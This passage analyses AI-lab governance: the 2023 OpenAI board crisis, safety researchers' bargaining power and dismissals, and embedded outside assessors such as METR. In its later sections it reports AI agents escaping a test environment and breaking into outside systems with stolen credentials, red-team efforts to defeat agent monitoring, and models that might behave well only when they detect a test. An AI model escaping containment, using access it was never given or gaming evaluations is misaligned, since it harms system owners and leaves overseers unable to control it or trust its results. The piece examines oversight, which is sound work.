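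| Other investors | Most of the value of their shares | Possibly a lawsuit against the board |

The employees were about to sell shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital, and perhaps others, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and Fortune (2023) judged it almost certain to fall through unless Altman came back.

Microsoft's estimate of $25 billion, which Nadella confirmed in a deposition, works out to about $32 million for each of the 770 employees. Senior researchers would have received far more than recent hires, and Microsoft never had to pay. Most of the staff could not have obtained such an offer alone, but as a group they had the kind of outside option that usually only a star has.

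To the independent directors, a mass departure mattered because of the damage it would do to OpenAI's mission, and people disagreed about how large that damage would be. OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit that exists to make a dangerous technology safe might do more good by closing than by continuing under a chief executive it cannot trust.

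Microsoft's offer weakened that argument, because if OpenAI collapsed, the same people would build the same kind of systems for a company that answered to shareholders instead of a nonprofit board. Toner testified in 2026 that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. She also said it made the threat of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

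Nadella said he had been trying to help the board regain control of its employees and keep them from scattering. In his deposition he called the hiring plan "definitely not my preferred thing", but said it would have been worse if the employees had gone to Microsoft's competitors. He may well have meant the offer as a precaution, but it still gave them jobs to go to if they left OpenAI.

In the enforcement model, an employer holds back when the chance of losing people, *p*, multiplied by the exit loss, *L*, is too high. OpenAI's board went ahead with firing Altman because it badly underestimated *p*. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited because most of the directors had been friendly with Altman, not because staff might leave. The threat to leave therefore did not prevent the firing,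 but it led the board to reverse its decision once the directors could see how large *p* was.

### Was the dismissal about safety?

Shear wrote on the Monday that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" (Fortune (2023)). WilmerHale, the law firm that conducted the outside review, held dozens of interviews and searched more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

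WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the board had rushed its decision, without making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

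Two of the former directors have since connected the loss of trust with safety. Toner said in a podcast interview, Metacast's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation*, that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board could not judge whether they worked. She also said the directors learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Altman has said that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology, and that the board had discussed building a chat product for months.

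In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from their experience that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. In a reply quoted in *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, Taylor and Summers rejected their claims about what had happened.

WilmerHale's conclusion and Toner's account can both be true. Directors may stop trusting a chief executive because of what he tells them about safety checks, even if they don't object to any particular product. But a disagreement about candour is harder to explain to employees than a dangerous model would be, and the board made little effort to explain it.

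More evidence came out in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman, Brockman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was bad for developing safe AI. Murati testified that Altman had once falsely claimed that lawyers had cleared a model to bypass an internal safety board (Particle's *OpenAI Trial*).

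Sutskever's account depends partly on Murati, since he said that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from her. He had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest and told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

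Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle who was right, because the jury found on 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)). The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI betray its mission also failed, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

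### Why did the employees sign?

Some employees were loyal to Altman. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had promised Altman and Brockman they would resign. Pachocki and the other researchers who left on Friday did so before Microsoft had publicly offered them jobs.

The other employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him, because the share sale probably depended on his return. But employees who signed out of loyalty stood to gain just as much, so we can't infer from the sale how many signed for the money. Sutskever, who also held shares, said he had not been worried about losing them. He told the jury that he changed sides, in what he called "a Hail Mary", because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI.

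Employees and Sutskever also came under pressure. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). Staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change his position. Once most of the company's 770 employees had signed the petition, anyone who refused would have risked standing out. According to Murati, employees organised it themselves, without Microsoft.

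In their letter, the employees complained that the board had never provided evidence for its allegations, despite many requests (Newsio's *Majority of OpenAI employees threaten to quit and join Microsoft* (2023)). Nadella could not get a clear answer from the directors either, and called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city". Sutskever agreed that the process had been rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

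Employees could sign the letter for reasons other than support for Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. She also said she later worried that the new directors had less safety experience than the ones they replaced.

Microsoft's offer gave employees a credible way to leave together, whatever their reasons for signing. Unhappy employees with nowhere to go could have done little except complain or resign one by one. The most serious challenge to the idea that leverage decided the outcome is that employees may have signed because they distrusted an unexplained decision. If the board had published its evidence on the Friday, fewer people might have signed, and the directors might have kept their seats.

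Nobody knows how many employees would have left. They wrote that they would leave "imminently" unless the board met their demands, but signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs. Altman told the staff on 29 November that OpenAI had not lost a single employee (OpenAI), so the threat was never tested. The directors had to decide without knowing, and they could have lost the company if they guessed wrong. No court had overruled them and Microsoft had no vote. They had the legal authority to keep Altman out, but this was of little use if the staff wouldn't work for them.

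### Why one laboratory has less power

A principal investigator can make it expensive for a university to enforce a rule, but cannot threaten it with the loss of its whole faculty. When Paul Aisen left for USC, UC San Diego lost most of a valuable programme, but its other laboratories carried on. At OpenAI, by contrast, only 23 employees would have remained if everyone who signed the letter had left.

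Aisen also needed his sponsors to switch and faced a legal fight over the trial database. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the computers it used, so the staff could probably have resumed much of their work quickly. California law rarely allows non-compete agreements, so OpenAI could not have used them to stop the staff from joining Microsoft.

The employees' shares also made a joint departure more likely. Someone who left alone would have given up valuable unvested shares, but if nearly everyone else left, those shares would have been worth very little and there would have been little reason to stay. Each new signature therefore gave the remaining employees another reason to sign, and Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone meant that nobody had to worry about being left without one. Professors have separate grants and rarely lose money when a colleague in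 another department leaves, so they have much less reason to follow.

Hiring OpenAI's whole staff would now be much harder to finance. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, nearly ten times its value in the planned share sale. If the cost of hiring everyone had grown in proportion, it would be about $250 billion. This estimate is rough because employees may now own a smaller share of the company, but very few employers could consider paying even half as much. A rival could still hire a single research team, but that would put less pressure on the board.

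The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its formal power when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. One of its committees oversees safety and security across OpenAI. If the Foundation has to use that power against a popular chief executive, it will need to show the staff its reasons before a rival makes them an offer.

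## AI safety staff and outside assessors

When OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in 2023, they got their chief executive back. Safety researchers are also hard to replace, and rivals hire them, so in principle they could use the same threat to demand more caution. They have sometimes won concessions, but in the clearest cases the company gave up little.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to give the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

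The promise was smaller than it sounds, because the 20% did not apply to computing power OpenAI acquired later. Suppose OpenAI's computing power doubled every year. If the team could use 20% of the 2023 computers throughout the four years, its share of the total would fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth. If it had only one year's use of those computers to spread evenly over the four years, its share would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

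Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Leike and Sutskever left that month. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI closed the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic later that month to do similar work.

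Leike was well known and a rival wanted him, yet OpenAI let him leave. One likely reason is that OpenAI would have had to take the chips he wanted from people building and running its products.

Leike's departure may also have hurt OpenAI less than losing a leading product researcher would have. Safety researchers publish much of their work, so a former employer can often keep using what they discover at a rival. But Leike had also helped develop the method of training models on human ratings that made ChatGPT possible, so Anthropic gained someone who could improve its products as well as their safety.

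### OpenAI's safety bodies since 2024

Since then OpenAI has relied more on committees. Its board created a Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left that September, when it became an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can delay the release of a model. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee could also halt a release.

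OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and advises the leadership on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company has disbanded two teams with broader responsibilities, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026.

A committee that can stop a release has more formal power than Leike had. But he complained about resources, and the power to delay a product does not give a research team any computer chips.

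### Three dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied mishandling information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They addressed the letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council.

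OpenAI said the next day an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company did not describe the information or name the policies. OpenAI had given much the same reason on the first day, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

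Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no more detail. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

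Both accounts could be partly right. OpenAI had brought METR in, so OpenAI's staff must have been allowed to tell METR something, and the dispute is presumably about how much, and how. An employee can break a confidentiality rule because they think safety requires it, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To decide between the accounts, we would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI treats product staff who share too much with a business partner.

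In an earlier, similar case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, in April 2024 over an allegedly leaked document. He said it contained ideas about safety, and that he had removed a sensitive detail before sending it to three outside researchers for comment. He also said he had annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. The two disputes do not show that OpenAI punishes criticism, because safety researchers talk to outsiders more than most employees do and so have more chances to break the rules.

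OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring the company's agents. This is evidence that OpenAI did not want to keep METR out altogether, though it may still have wanted more control over what its employees told METR.

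Whatever the reason, being hard to replace did not protect the three. They wrote in their letter that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI. They had an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible. At the University of Washington, staff who had seen earlier complaints about Michael Katze fail thought it useless to complain again. Researchers who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs may similarly keep a concern to themselves.

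### When employees changed a company's mind

Two months before the dismissals, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

Their appeal to the government makes sense. An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, along with any star researchers who would rather work faster, so its leaders could agree with such a letter and still refuse to act on it. A rule that covered all the companies would remove that reason for refusing.

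The 1,100 signatories had less power over any one employer than OpenAI's staff had in 2023, because they came from several companies, and Anthropic alone employs thousands of people.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The essay's title and timing suggest the letter had some influence. But AI agents had broken into real companies' systems that summer, and Amodei had been warning about the dangers of AI for years, so he might have written it anyway.

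Staff pressure had a clearer effect at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

The other case concerns OpenAI's exit agreements. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance there, had refused to sign, although he said the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares.

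Neither company gave up much. The Maven contract was a tiny part of Google's business, and OpenAI lost only the power to silence former employees, at a time when using it would have caused a scandal. The Superalignment team's computing power would have been a much larger concession, and the staff failed to get it. Researchers' scarcity therefore strengthens their demands for safety, but those demands often require the company to forgo money, whereas demands for faster progress usually help it make money.

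A safety researcher's threat to leave is also weaker than a star product researcher's, because carrying it out removes a critic from the company's meetings rather than strengthening a competitor. Companies that recruit partly through a reputation for caution have more to fear, because a public resignation over safety could put off future candidates. Anthropic is the obvious example, so its safety staff may have more bargaining power than those elsewhere.

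### Assessors inside the companies

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company but for another organisation, so the company cannot threaten the assessor's salary or career the way it can threaten an employee's.

OpenAI has let independent groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those groups mainly tested the models rather than the company. In a pilot exercise in February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.

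Anthropic went further on 15 October 2026, when it announced that six METR employees had access much like its own staff's. It gave them equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions.

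Anthropic says it chose this arrangement because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety without helping malicious users or competitors. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, which have less access and more limited rights to publish.

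In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication. A delay could matter a great deal if OpenAI released a new model before the assessor published a warning about it.

### Who pays, and who can end the access

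METR is funded by donations. It says it has never accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. But it does use large amounts of free computing from AI companies, in the form of tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months (METR's *Updates*).

Other assessors have closer commercial ties to the industry. Accenture has a partnership with Anthropic to advise businesses on using Anthropic's model, Claude. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, sells tools for studying how models work internally, and Anthropic invested in it in 2025. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but its consultants would still find it awkward to announce that a product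 they recommend is unsafe.

METR's critics think it isn't independent either. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that the free tokens are worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands.

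The social ties are probably the most serious of these problems, and university biosafety committees have them too. Few people understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to assess them, and many of those people know one another. An assessor with no such ties might not know enough to recognise a misleading test result.

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced that METR could publish without the company's approval. That right answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't help METR investigate anything after losing access.

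METR depends on Anthropic for access rather than money. With $71 million in commitments, it could easily afford to walk away, but it could not get the same information anywhere else. Ending the arrangement would also hurt Anthropic. It has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators, and an expelled assessor could tell the public what had happened. The more Anthropic relies on METR's presence to reassure people, the more it would lose if METR left in protest.

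### What METR has found

The table shows some of METR's work at the two companies in 2026. Only the last item involved the high level of access that Anthropic described in October.

| Published | Company | What METR did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Anthropic | Spent three weeks trying to defeat some of its internal monitoring and security systems | Several new vulnerabilities |
| 8 May | Anthropic | Reviewed its February report on the risks of automated AI research | The report did not support its own conclusion |
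| 20 October | Anthropic | Reviewed its August report on the risks of misalignment | Risk probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
| 22 October | OpenAI | Spent three weeks, with Redwood Research, trying to defeat its monitoring of AI agents | Several new vulnerabilities |
| 5 November | Anthropic | Assessed how much AI was speeding up its research | Risk low, but AI may have crossed a warning threshold |

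METR's criticism in May evidently had some effect. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original because it expected Anthropic to revise its report.

The October review concerned misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk in August from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged that "low" was probably right for the models Anthropic had in July, but mainly because those models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason is much less durable, since each new generation of models is more capable.

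They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The outside assessors were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they depended on what its authors had chosen to include. Even full access might not be enough, because a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test could mislead both the company and the assessors.

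METR did this review under older terms, which gave Anthropic the right to veto it. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but while it held a veto, the public could not be sure that every critical review would be published.

On 5 November METR published two documents based on much wider access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new version of the threshold among the changes to its safety policy since the previous report.

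The wider access let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the most likely figure just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic had also written that its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it hid how close to two the company thought the factor was.

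Readers cannot check METR's reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR said that in the pilot exercise that spring, the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in its report. Anthropic had described its right to redact as narrow, but in practice the right covered any information not already public.

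Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a respectable reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic had accelerated its research would help rivals do the same, which could make AI more dangerous and cost Anthropic money. METR was also free to say that Anthropic had redacted evidence, describe the important redactions in general terms and publish its main conclusions. The public therefore learned what METR thought and how much of the evidence was missing, and had to decide whether to trust METR.

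Preparing for an assessor can turn up problems before the assessor looks at anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth case in it, from January (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Without METR, this case might have stayed hidden for much longer. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

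### Can an assessor stop anything?

The published terms don't give METR or OpenAI's other assessors the power to halt a training run or block a release. They can warn the company and then the public. When NIH wanted better quarantine arrangements at Wisconsin, it could threaten the grant, but METR gives the companies no money to withhold.

A warning would have more influence if the company had already promised to act on it. Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to slow down or stop when it could not show that the risks were under control, even if its competitors did not. Anthropic dropped these commitments in the third version. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained about the change. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility, and listed safety measures it had taken at a cost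 to its business, such as strict safeguards against the misuse of its models for biological weapons.

At OpenAI, an assessor could take a warning to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. But its members, who are OpenAI directors, would have to be willing to overrule the company's executives. The board had the legal authority to fire Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days after most employees threatened to leave.

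Only a government could make assessors' findings binding in a way that a company can't undo. Anthropic drafted a bill for Congress that would have let the federal government block some AI systems, but Calvin argued that the bill set an enormously high bar for blocking them and would have overridden significant parts of state law.
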